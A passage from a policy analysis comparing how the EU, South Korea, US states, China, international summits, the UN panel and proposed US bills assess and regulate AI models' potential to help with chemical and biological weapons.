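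So far the Commission has not published a CBRN evaluation under Article 92 or a finding that a company's CBRN assessment was wrong. The main constraint may be a shortage of skilled staff. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and urged the Commission to recruit faster and pay more, as the British institute does. Until the AI Office can repeat at least some of the companies' chemical and biological tests, its right to inspect will work mainly as a deterrent.

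### South Korea and the American states

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers many uses of AI and has a separate provision on the safety of very large systems. The implementing decree sets the threshold for that provision at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, ten times the European figure. It also adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. A model can therefore be subject to all the European duties without meeting the Korean criteria.

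A developer whose system meets the test must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties broadly resemble those in Article 55. But Korea's act does not name chemical or biological weapons, and it has no equivalent of the European Code's list of risks that a developer must always assess. The act leaves companies to decide whether a threat to human life includes such weapons, though they could reasonably conclude that it does.

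The penalties are also much lighter. Fines under the act go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. A fine that size would be trivial for a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so the pressure to comply would have to come mostly from the ministry's orders and the harm to the company's reputation.

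California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models give expert-level help with chemical and biological weapons. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, places similar duties on developers of frontier models, and legislators in Illinois have taken up the same approach.

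### China's law, frameworks and standards

Chinese documents describe the danger from AI-enabled weapons more directly than Korean law does, but the most explicit ones are not binding. The binding law is the older Biosecurity Law, which has been in force since April 2021 and concerns biology in general. It bans developing, producing or possessing biological weapons. When monitoring or a report suggests a biosecurity risk, government departments must investigate and assess it, then take any measures needed to control it.

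This duty falls on the state, so it is closer to the American bill of 2023 than to the AI Act. The law as adopted in 2020 does not mention AI models or require their developers to test for dangerous biological knowledge. Officials could still use its general wording to assess a worrying model as a possible biosecurity risk, much as American health officials could have done under their existing duty to track threats. The law does not cover chemical weapons.

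In September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It tells developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training sets. The US Department of Homeland Security had made a similar recommendation that spring.

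Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and explains the problem in more detail. Developers train models on broad collections of text that include the basic science behind these weapons, and models can also retrieve more information when they answer. The framework says that without effective control, extremists and terrorists could gain the relevant knowledge and abilities, which would undermine existing controls on weapons. Version 2.0 also proposes grading AI risks by severity, taking account of a system's capabilities, where people use it and how widely.

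The change from version 1.0 to version 2.0 matters for policy because, if basic science is part of the problem, filtering out obviously sensitive documents will not be enough. A model can combine harmless-looking facts from many sources. But neither version sets a test for chemical or biological knowledge or a score at which a developer must stop. Both are guidance, which a company can legally ignore.

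China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024 to support these reviews tells providers to pay attention to the possible use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons. But its detailed tests mostly cover politically forbidden content, discrimination, privacy and other people's rights, so a chatbot could pass them without anyone measuring how well it solves virology laboratory problems.

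The Chinese document that most resembles the European Code is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published it in July 2025. It sets out steps for developers to identify, analyse, evaluate and mitigate risks, and includes biological and chemical misuse among the main dangers. Its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings, and its "red lines" mark a level of risk that it treats as intolerable.

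The laboratory also applied the framework to a set of recent Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed a yellow line, and they said that a firmer answer would need more detailed work on threats. The result is cautious, like OpenAI's precautionary rating of the same month. The work also shows that Chinese researchers can do an assessment much like the one the EU requires. Companies in China may adopt the method, but no regulator requires them to use it or to stop at a red line.

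## International statements and joint scientific reports

People can download an open-weight model in places where a given country's laws do not apply. Since 2023, governments have therefore also worked on the problem together through summit declarations, joint scientific reports and the two treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. This work has mostly produced shared descriptions of the danger and shared evidence, and none of it places a direct legal duty on AI developers.

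### The summit declarations

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the first declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023 (AI Safety Summit, 2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. They wrote that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and that they were especially concerned about fields "such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The declaration doesn't name biological weapons or mention chemistry, but it covers "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities, which could include a tool for designing proteins.

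The signatories made few verifiable commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to their own circumstances and support an international research network.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) that a model could pose a severe risk if it were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. The UK government, which co-chaired the summit, singled out this passage in its announcement of the outcome, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

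The Seoul wording covers help with developing, producing, acquiring or using a weapon, and with its means of delivery. A model that only helped someone release an agent would therefore count, but it is doubtful that it would under the American bill of 2023. Ministers also wanted assessors to consider what a model could do "without appropriate mitigations", that is, before the developer adds safeguards.

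The passage also has important limits. It covers only non-state actors, as does UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the ministers cite and which requires states to keep these weapons from such actors. It does not cover help for a state's weapons programme, although the Syrian government and Russia were responsible for some of the best-documented chemical attacks of recent years. The statement refers throughout to frontier models, so it leaves out the narrow tools that the Bletchley text had included. The ministers also did not define "meaningfully", so two governments could accept the same trial results and still disagree about whether a model's help was meaningful.

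The emphasis had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025, where the final statement dealt mainly with inclusion, sustainability and a diverse AI industry. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed it, and that the United States and Britain refused. The British government objected that the statement did not deal adequately with national security. This objection was justified for chemical and biological weapons, which the statement does not mention.

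Neither does the declaration that governments endorsed at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi a year later. It calls for "industry-led voluntary measures" on security and describes several voluntary platforms and guidelines. One of these, the Trusted AI Commons, will collect tools, benchmarks and good practice that everyone can use. Such a platform could spread sound testing methods, but it is poorly suited to the most sensitive chemical and biological questions, which the testing institutes keep secret. Much of the rest of the declaration is about giving more countries access to AI, including for scientific research.

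| Declaration | Signatories | United States | China | Reference to the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Biotechnology only |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | None |

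The New Delhi figures come from the official list. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries when the declaration appeared and noted that it contained no concrete commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as stronger on investment than on binding promises.

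Broad membership has some value. Russia and Iran, which had not signed at Bletchley or Seoul, endorsed the New Delhi text. But governments with very different interests could agree on that text partly because it commits them to so little. The only declaration that clearly describes the weapons risk has the fewest signatories, and China did not sign it.

### The thresholds promised in Seoul

The Seoul ministers also said that they would work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risk would be severe unless someone reduced it. They planned to do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported this as a commitment to agree on thresholds collectively, but the text is weaker, because a government could have kept the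 promise by making a proposal that everyone else rejected.

Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration contains a threshold for chemical or biological capability. AI companies have written most of the thresholds now in use, under voluntary frameworks and, in Europe, under the Code of Practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

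Political differences are only part of the explanation. Suppose governments had set the threshold at a model that doubles a novice's odds of completing a set of laboratory tasks. Even a trial as large as the American one, which had 153 novices, would miss an effect of that size more than half the time. Governments could instead use a score on a written test, which is quick and cheap to measure, but they would need to agree on how that score relates to an attack.

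Governments could have agreed on a vaguer threshold, such as "significant help for novices with known weapons", which is similar to phrases companies already use. That would have given governments a common vocabulary, though each would have had to decide for itself when a model had reached that level.

### A shared scientific review

After the Bletchley summit, governments acted on the promise of a shared scientific understanding by supporting an international review of research on advanced AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. An update that October, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), concluded from preliminary tests that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", but called the evidence limited and contested. The February 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025 and has a separate section on chemical and biological risks.

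More than 100 experts contributed to that edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the EU and the UN, nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list of nominators does not include the United States, although many of the writers work at American institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute supplied most of the secretariat.

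Nominating an expert did not commit a government to the findings. The panel gave only technical advice, and the writers had full control of the text. They make no policy recommendations and state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. This independence lets the writers describe disagreements that diplomats would probably have negotiated away, but it also means that no government has to respond.

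Bengio and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI can provide detailed information relevant to chemical and biological weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions and help when a procedure fails. They don't estimate how much this raises the risk. They say it is still hard to tell how much the need for equipment, regulated materials and practical skill hinders attackers.

### The evidence behind the review

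The clearest evidence of improvement comes from tests of knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

A graph in the review shows the best models approaching or passing expert level on several such tests. Its data come from documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the governments that read the review are relying heavily on developers' reports about their own products. The results may well be accurate, and the British institute's tests are broadly consistent with them.

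Companies' precautions are a second kind of evidence. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards. Google DeepMind did so after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think became its first model to trigger an early warning for chemical and biological risk under the company's own framework. These similar decisions merit governments' attention, though they do not prove that the models could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.

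The review describes the results on uplift as mixed. Small early studies found little or no effect, but a newer one found that models without safeguards helped substantially compared with the internet alone. That study was Anthropic's own, and its participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues wrote that such studies and new tests suggested AI could help substantially more than the internet, but that larger studies would have to confirm this.

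The 2026 edition mentions a trial funded by the Frontier Model Forum that had not yet reported its results. That trial, which had 153 novices, later neither confirmed nor refuted the suggestion. The edition's discussion of uplift therefore lacks the results of the most informative laboratory trial then in progress.

The review covers specialised tools more fully than its title might suggest. It classifies models that predict the structures of many kinds of biological molecule as general-purpose AI, because scientists can adapt them to different tasks. Its list includes AlphaFold 3 and the genome model Evo 2. The review therefore covers some tools that the EU's AI Act probably does not.

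The review cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. Many of the tools are probably harmless and need none, but the figure suggests that few developers routinely consider misuse before release. Chat interfaces are making some tools easier for inexperienced people to operate, and Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much difference this makes.

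### Where the experts disagree

Contributors to the review disagree about the danger. Some think access to general-purpose AI already makes it somewhat easier to develop a weapon than access to the internet alone. Others stress that a novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complicated procedures. These positions are partly compatible, since AI may help with some steps and not others.

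A related dispute is whether AI mainly helps novices, which would increase the number of people who might succeed, or mainly makes experts more efficient, which would add fewer dangerous people but let existing ones do more. These possibilities call for different tests and responses. For example, limiting access to vetted users works better against unknown novices than against a trained scientist with a respectable employer.

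There is also no agreement on openly available biological tools, because the features that make them worrying also help with medical research. Bengio and colleagues describe the choice between restricting these tools and supporting their development, but don't say which governments should prefer. They are more definite about defences that would work whatever the source of an outbreak, such as better disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and drugs that act against many viruses.

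Chemical weapons receive less attention than biological ones throughout. The review acknowledges that researchers have studied them less, and its diagram of the steps towards a weapon covers only biology. Because a joint scientific report relies on existing research, governments that want a better account of chemical risk would have to fund more studies first.

### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel has 40 members from every region, who serve three-year terms independently of governments and companies.

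Biological misuse is a small part of the UN panel's agenda. The panel's report covers seven broad domains, from economics to children's safety, one of which combines security with environmental effects. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* lists biological threats, after fraud and cyberattacks, among the ways people could exploit AI.

The panel's comments on institutions are more useful to governments that want to assess the weapons risk. According to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, the panel calls evaluation methods underdeveloped and the bodies that could provide independent assessments "embryonic". Most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the newest models, and existing safety tools often rely on the limited test data that companies disclose. The shortage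 of expertise is probably worse for chemical and biological risks, because assessing them requires specialists in weapons as well as in AI.

Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The two reports therefore share a leader and much of the same published research, so a similar warning in both should not count as two independent findings. They reach different audiences, however. The UN panel's next annual report will inform a second meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, which gives its work a regular place in diplomacy that the earlier review lacks.

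### The weapons conventions

The treaties make some of the missing research harder. Bengio and colleagues warn that scientists who study whether AI helps people develop a weapon might inadvertently break national security laws or one of the two conventions. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and must then argue about how well these represent the real task. Governments could help by stating clearly which experiments are lawful, which would cost much less than a trial.

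The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention already cover weapons that AI helped to design. The first applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" when they have no peaceful justification. The second bans toxic chemicals intended for prohibited purposes, whether or not they appear on its lists. Detecting a violation is difficult. Routine declarations and inspections under the chemical convention depend heavily on its lists, which would not include a newly designed molecule.

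The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention have very different means of dealing with AI-enabled threats. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the chemical convention, employs inspectors and has a scientific advisory board. A temporary working group under that board studies what AI means for the convention. The group focuses mainly on chemical risk, which is unusual in international discussions of AI. The board can only advise, and member states decide what to do with its recommendations.

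The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Negotiations on a system of inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In December 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate includes scientific developments and verification, and AI is relevant to both. Members have also discussed a permanent mechanism for reviewing advances in science, which could assess AI regularly rather than at occasional meetings. But the working group decides by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. Members are due to hold their next review conference by the end of 2027.

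In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The system would look for violations rather than assess whether AI helps anyone commit them.

The speech left open who would run the system, which data governments would provide and who would investigate an alert. An AI system might detect a pattern in scientific papers, purchases and satellite images that human analysts had missed. But the convention bans work according to its purpose, and the equipment for making a vaccine can look much like the equipment for making a weapon. Investigators would usually have to visit the site to tell the difference, and the convention has no inspectors. Governments would also have to trust whoever built the system, which would be difficult for states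 that do not trust one another's declarations.

### Cooperation between testing institutes

The Seoul ministers expected their safety institutes to share good practice and test data "as appropriate" and to write testing guidelines together. Several institutes then formed a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The current name omits the word "safety" and describes the members' shared technical work.

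That work could help with chemical and biological assessment even when an exercise concerns something else, such as fraud. Institutes need to agree on how many times to run each test, how much computing power to allow a model and how to choose the experts it is compared with. These choices affect virology scores as much as hacking scores. Governments can agree on them without sharing their most sensitive material.

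Sharing the dangerous questions is harder. Each additional country makes a leak more likely, and some members may not have staff with the necessary clearance. A small group of institutes could instead run the same secret test separately and compare only the scores. This would show whether their results were consistent, though other countries would still have to trust a test they had not seen.

### The United States and China

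In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. An agreement between them would cover most of the industry. The two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the UN panel's figures in The Indian Express. Their institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models the panel counted for 2025.

The United States and China have each acknowledged AI-enabled chemical and biological threats, in the White House's AI plan and China's 2025 safety framework. China did not join the Seoul statement, so the two countries have never both signed a summit text that acknowledges these threats.

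Scientists may have made the risk of AI-enabled biological misuse easier to raise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a statement from an April 2026 meeting in London, part of a series that brings together Chinese and Western researchers. The participants warned that AI was reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse, partly because it was increasingly able to help design pathogens. The statement has no official authority. The same publication notes that evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert opinion, with little from real events.

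Chemical and biological misuse by non-state groups would be a sensible subject for the dialogue, since neither government gains if a terrorist succeeds. Detailed discussion would still be awkward, because explaining why a model is dangerous might require officials to reveal what their specialists know about weapons or how well they can test a foreign model. They could begin with less sensitive matters, such as whom to call when a company finds that someone has used its model to seek a weapon, and what each side expects a developer to do before releasing model weights, which cannot be withdrawn afterward.

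## How the frameworks compare in scope

Governments that have considered AI-enabled weapons describe the danger in similar terms, but they differ over who must assess it, which AI systems the assessment covers and what happens afterwards. The table compares seven frameworks on the six questions. Two are not in effect because Congress never passed the 2023 bill and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

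| Framework | Who assesses, and why | Weapons | AI systems | How often | Access and readers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | A senior health official, by statute | Biological and chemical, perhaps only novel ones | Any AI | No set interval | No right to models, no duty to publish | Undefined "initiatives" |
| Executive Order 14110 | Homeland Security and the National Academies, by presidential order | CBRN in one assessment, biology in the other | General models and biological tools | Once | Large developers' test results; both reports public | Recommendations |
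| Current American arrangements | A federal testing centre, by agreement; large developers, under state law | CBRN | Mainly frontier models | No set federal interval | Voluntary access; few public results | Voluntary fixes, state fines |
| British testing | The AI Security Institute, by government decision | Chemical and biological | Mainly general-purpose models | As models appear | Voluntary access; public trends, secret tests | Advice |
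| EU rules | Developers, by law | CBRN, under the Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | At release, then every six months for leading models | Full report to the AI Office, which can also test models | Safeguards, fines, withdrawal |
| China's 2025 framework | Developers, as guidance | Nuclear, biological and chemical | AI in general | No set interval | No access, no compulsory report | Nothing binding |
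| International statements | Nobody has a duty | Chemical and biological, in the Seoul text | Frontier models, in the Seoul text | At summits; yearly scientific reviews | No access; public texts | Nothing binding |

The frameworks also differ in what they cover. The bill and the order called for a government body to assess AI as a whole, whereas the EU rules require a company to assess its own model. A company can fix or withhold its model, but it knows little about who might attack. A government department can draw on intelligence and consider a chatbot, a design tool and a commercial laboratory together, but its findings about AI in general do not oblige any developer to change a product.

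### A closed chatbot and an open protein model

Two hypothetical models illustrate the gaps in the frameworks' coverage. One is a closed chatbot that a large company trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sells worldwide. The other is a protein model that an American university trained with 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequences, and published for anyone to download. It proposes protein sequences but cannot hold a conversation.

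That size is realistic. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2, an open genome model, has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 9.3 trillion units of sequence. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per unit of data, which gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, for the training.

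| Framework | Closed chatbot | Open protein model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Requires a general assessment | Requires a general assessment |
| Executive Order 14110, while in force | Requires a general assessment and a developer's report | Requires a general assessment; developer's report **uncertain** |
| Current American arrangements | State law requires one; federal testing permitted | Permits one |
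| British testing | Permits one, if the company agrees | Permits one |
| EU rules | Require one | Probably miss it; **uncertain** |
| China's framework | Permits one | Permits one; a separate state duty is **uncertain** |
| International statements | Permit one | Permit one, but Seoul's wording misses the model |

The bill before the U.S. Congress in 2023 gave open-source models and large language models as examples, so both the protein model and the chatbot fit its scope. An official could still have complied without testing either one. If "novel" applied to every weapon on the bill's list, the protein model would fit better than the chatbot.

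The protein model would have exceeded the biological threshold in Biden's order tenfold. But the reporting duty, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe it, applied to "companies", while the parallel duty for large computing clusters applied to "entities", so a university could have argued that it did not have to report such a model. The question no longer has any practical effect because the order was revoked.

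California's law requires the chatbot's developer to publish how it assesses catastrophic risks if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law does not cover the protein model, which used a hundredth of the computing power needed to qualify. The US federal policy on high-risk research does not cover most purely computational work, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The federal testing centre and Britain's institute could both download the protein model and examine it, but neither is obliged to. Britain's institute would need the company's consent to test the chatbot before release.

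European law is the hardest to apply. The protein model used a tenth of the computing power at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the Commission's guidelines probably exclude it from the general-purpose category because it does not generate language. However, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think some biological models could count as general-purpose if regulators accepted that performing several tasks within one field is general enough. The university might then have to provide technical documentation, but it would have to carry out a weapons assessment only if the model also posed systemic risk. The act also exempts some scientific research, which could remove the model from its scope altogether.

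The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would partly address this gap. An advisory group would monitor biological AI models and warn EU institutions about any that seemed to pose "biological systemic risk". The group could refer cases to the bodies that oversee the AI Act, but those bodies might still lack power over models that are not general-purpose.

China's framework recommends precautions for both models but does not require them. A separate law requires Chinese officials to investigate suspected biosecurity risks, but it is unclear whether publishing a protein model would trigger that duty. Among the international texts, the Bletchley text could cover the protein model, unlike the Seoul text, but neither requires anyone to examine it.

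European and Californian law, at least, therefore require someone to assess the chatbot today. The protein model may well be harmless, but no framework now in operation clearly requires anyone to check.

### How long a duty lasts

The simplest argument for a statute is that Executive Order 14110 was in force for less than 15 months. Sherwood-Randall, who was Biden's homeland security adviser, and colleagues add that a president acting alone has limited reach. The White House's controls on research apply mainly to federally funded laboratories, and NIST cannot make companies follow its AI safety standards.

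The federal testing centre also depends on the administration in office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in its current form, and a bipartisan bill would establish it by law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Senator Markey made a broader case for legislation in 2023. In MeriTalk's *Senators Want Assessment of AI Created Biosecurity Threats*, he said the government had "fallen behind before" on the risks of new technologies and should not repeat the mistake.

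The record does not clearly favour statutes over executive documents. The revoked executive order led to two published assessments, partly because it set dates for delivering one and commissioning the other. Trump left another executive document, the national security memorandum of October 2024, in place. The report required by the 2022 law on catastrophic risk came late, and planners made little use of the older CBRN assessments, some of which Congress had required. The 2023 bill set no deadline for the duty it would have imposed, so officials could have neglected it even more easily.

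Funding is a separate problem. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer used one speech to call for compulsory reviews of AI models and for more staff and funding for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Congress created that agency by law in 2018, but it still has to compete for money every year. The health department's preparedness office would have had to do the same, because the 2023 bill authorised no funds.

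A statute can also make a weak arrangement permanent. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would write CBRN evaluations into law, which would protect them from a change of president, but developers could still refuse to take part. A statute helps most with work that officials must repeat, provided that it sets dates and Congress pays for the staff. For a single study, an order with a deadline probably works better than a law without one.

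### Breadth and access

The 2023 bill's question covers the protein model that the EU rules probably miss. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose similarly broad regulation, which would cover models below the general compute threshold if they had worrying biological capabilities or were trained on biological data.

The leading proposal in Congress would instead repeat the European gap. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, applies only to models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, use a "broad data set" and are "designed for generality of output". The protein model used far too little computing power and would probably fail the other two conditions. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the act to small biological models that became more dangerous.

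However, a broad scope can leave priorities unclear. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University complained that the government had given no guidance on which risks were most important to evaluate. It wants measures limited to AI capabilities that could lead to a pathogen causing mass casualties worldwide. The 2023 bill sets no such priority, so a small office could spend as long on a minor toxin as on a pandemic virus. But the narrower approach would leave out chemical weapons and most toxins, including the single-molecule designs that the National Academies thought were already feasible.

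These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the Center is mainly concerned about rules that might slow useful research, whereas the bill would have started an official inquiry. A government can run a broad inquiry fairly cheaply and then impose duties only on the few kinds of model that merit them.

Officials' lack of special access under the bill would matter much more for the chatbot than for the protein model. Officials who can use only the public version of a chatbot see its answers with the company's safeguards applied, which supports Gottheimer's case for a compulsory review before release. Anyone can download the protein model, inspect it and retrain it. Under the bill, officials could therefore have assessed this kind of model, which the European rules tend to miss, though only after publication.

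Closed biological tools are harder to assess than open ones. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 protein model through an online service and lets academic researchers download a smaller, less capable version, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. Under the 2023 bill, officials could have tested the smaller version freely but would have needed the company's help to examine the full one. The EU's rules might not cover either version. Even with full access, officials could not answer every question, because some tests of a design are too dangerous to run.

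### The speed of assessment

The bill suggested only one public report, a summary in the National Health Security Strategy, which appears every four years. A summary in the 2022 edition would have described models that did worse than biologists on the British institute's exam. The best models had overtaken the biologists well before the next edition was due in 2026.

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* calls current American governance "fragmented and slow". Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn in the centre's other study that each month of delay lets capabilities spread and makes later control harder. They cite Evo 1, an earlier genome model whose developers left some viral data out of its training. Other researchers retrained the published model with the missing data and significantly improved its predictions of dangerous traits. DNA suppliers and vaccine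 planners could still have learned what to prepare for from a report written after the model's release, even though it could not have reversed the retraining.

The *FRONTIER Act* would allow a faster response in an emergency. Government-licensed private evaluators would examine how the largest developers manage risk. An evaluator that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The 72 hours would start only when the evaluator reached that finding, so the deadline wouldn't shorten the testing beforehand.

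Emergency referrals also cannot replace regular reports to Congress, because they cover only exceptional cases. Legislators need to know whether the risk is growing, whether agencies have acted on earlier findings and whether the work needs more money. Under the same act, Congress would receive a report every six months on the use of emergency powers. GAO would report each year on whether the evaluators were independent of the AI industry. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose that the regulator send Congress anonymised lessons from safety incidents.

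GAO's audits of the older CBRN assessments are a good argument for this kind of scrutiny because they revealed how little planners used the assessments. The objection to periodic reports applies only if they are the sole safeguard. Officials could test each important model before release and also report to Congress every year, in time for the next budget decisions.

### Proposals for a combined mandate

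Sherwood-Randall and colleagues make the most complete proposal. They want Congress to give the federal testing centre power to decide which models to cover, set risk thresholds, test models and issue binding rules on biology. The centre would consult experts from the health, energy and defence departments. Developers would have to test qualifying models for biological and chemical misuse before release, keep the results and test again after major updates. The biological tests would consider, among other things, whether a model helps non-experts overcome their lack of practical skill. Outsiders would have to be able to reproduce the results.

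AI companies have asked for some of the same measures. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national rules based on capability. OpenAI's proposal includes common testing methods, independent assessment, incident reports and checks before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Those checks concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so a model could pass them and still give dangerous help to someone who asked for it.

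Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want developers of open biological models to document the risk of misuse before publishing the weights. A university laboratory may lack the staff to control access safely, so they also propose a federal platform where researchers could host their tools, with checks on users and monitoring for suspicious activity. The platform would suit the protein model, but many scientists would probably object. Google DeepMind loosened its restrictions on AlphaFold 3 after researchers criticised them.

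The proposals differ over who should do the testing. The Belfer Center's study of AI-enabled biotechnology favours licensed private auditors working towards safety outcomes that the government defines. The *FRONTIER Act* would give evaluators access to unredacted records at any time, but only at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Anthropic has pitched a draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Private evaluators could add scarce expertise quickly, but they would have a reason to please the companies that hire them, and Gottheimer does not accept them as a substitute for a government review.

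The proposals also differ on who could stop a model. The *FRONTIER Act* would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend one for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full written finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called that draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the *FRONTIER Act*.

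Both bills set a high threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to CNA, Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons but not chemical ones. The *FRONTIER Act* covers both, but counts only assistance "that is not publicly available". A chatbot often helps by explaining and combining public information, so a company could argue that even substantial help to a novice did not count.

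Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would let the testing centre hire faster and set pay individually, because it has to compete with technology companies for the staff it needs to exercise its legal powers. They would also bring health, defence, energy, commerce and intelligence experts together in one team.

These proposals focus on what AI models can do, so a combined mandate would also need an assessment of who might use them. Another pending bill, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorist threats from generative AI, including threats involving CBRN weapons. It would leave out state programmes and accidents. The 2023 bill would have suited this role better, because it covered accidents and built on an existing duty to track threats with the intelligence agencies. Health officials could use the testing centre's results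 in that wider assessment without testing every model themselves.

State law is another source of disagreement. The *FRONTIER Act* would override state rules on the same subjects, including those in California and New York. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept this only if the federal standard protects the public at least as well. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now revising the bill to override only weaker state laws and may proceed without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain because the president is a Republican (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).
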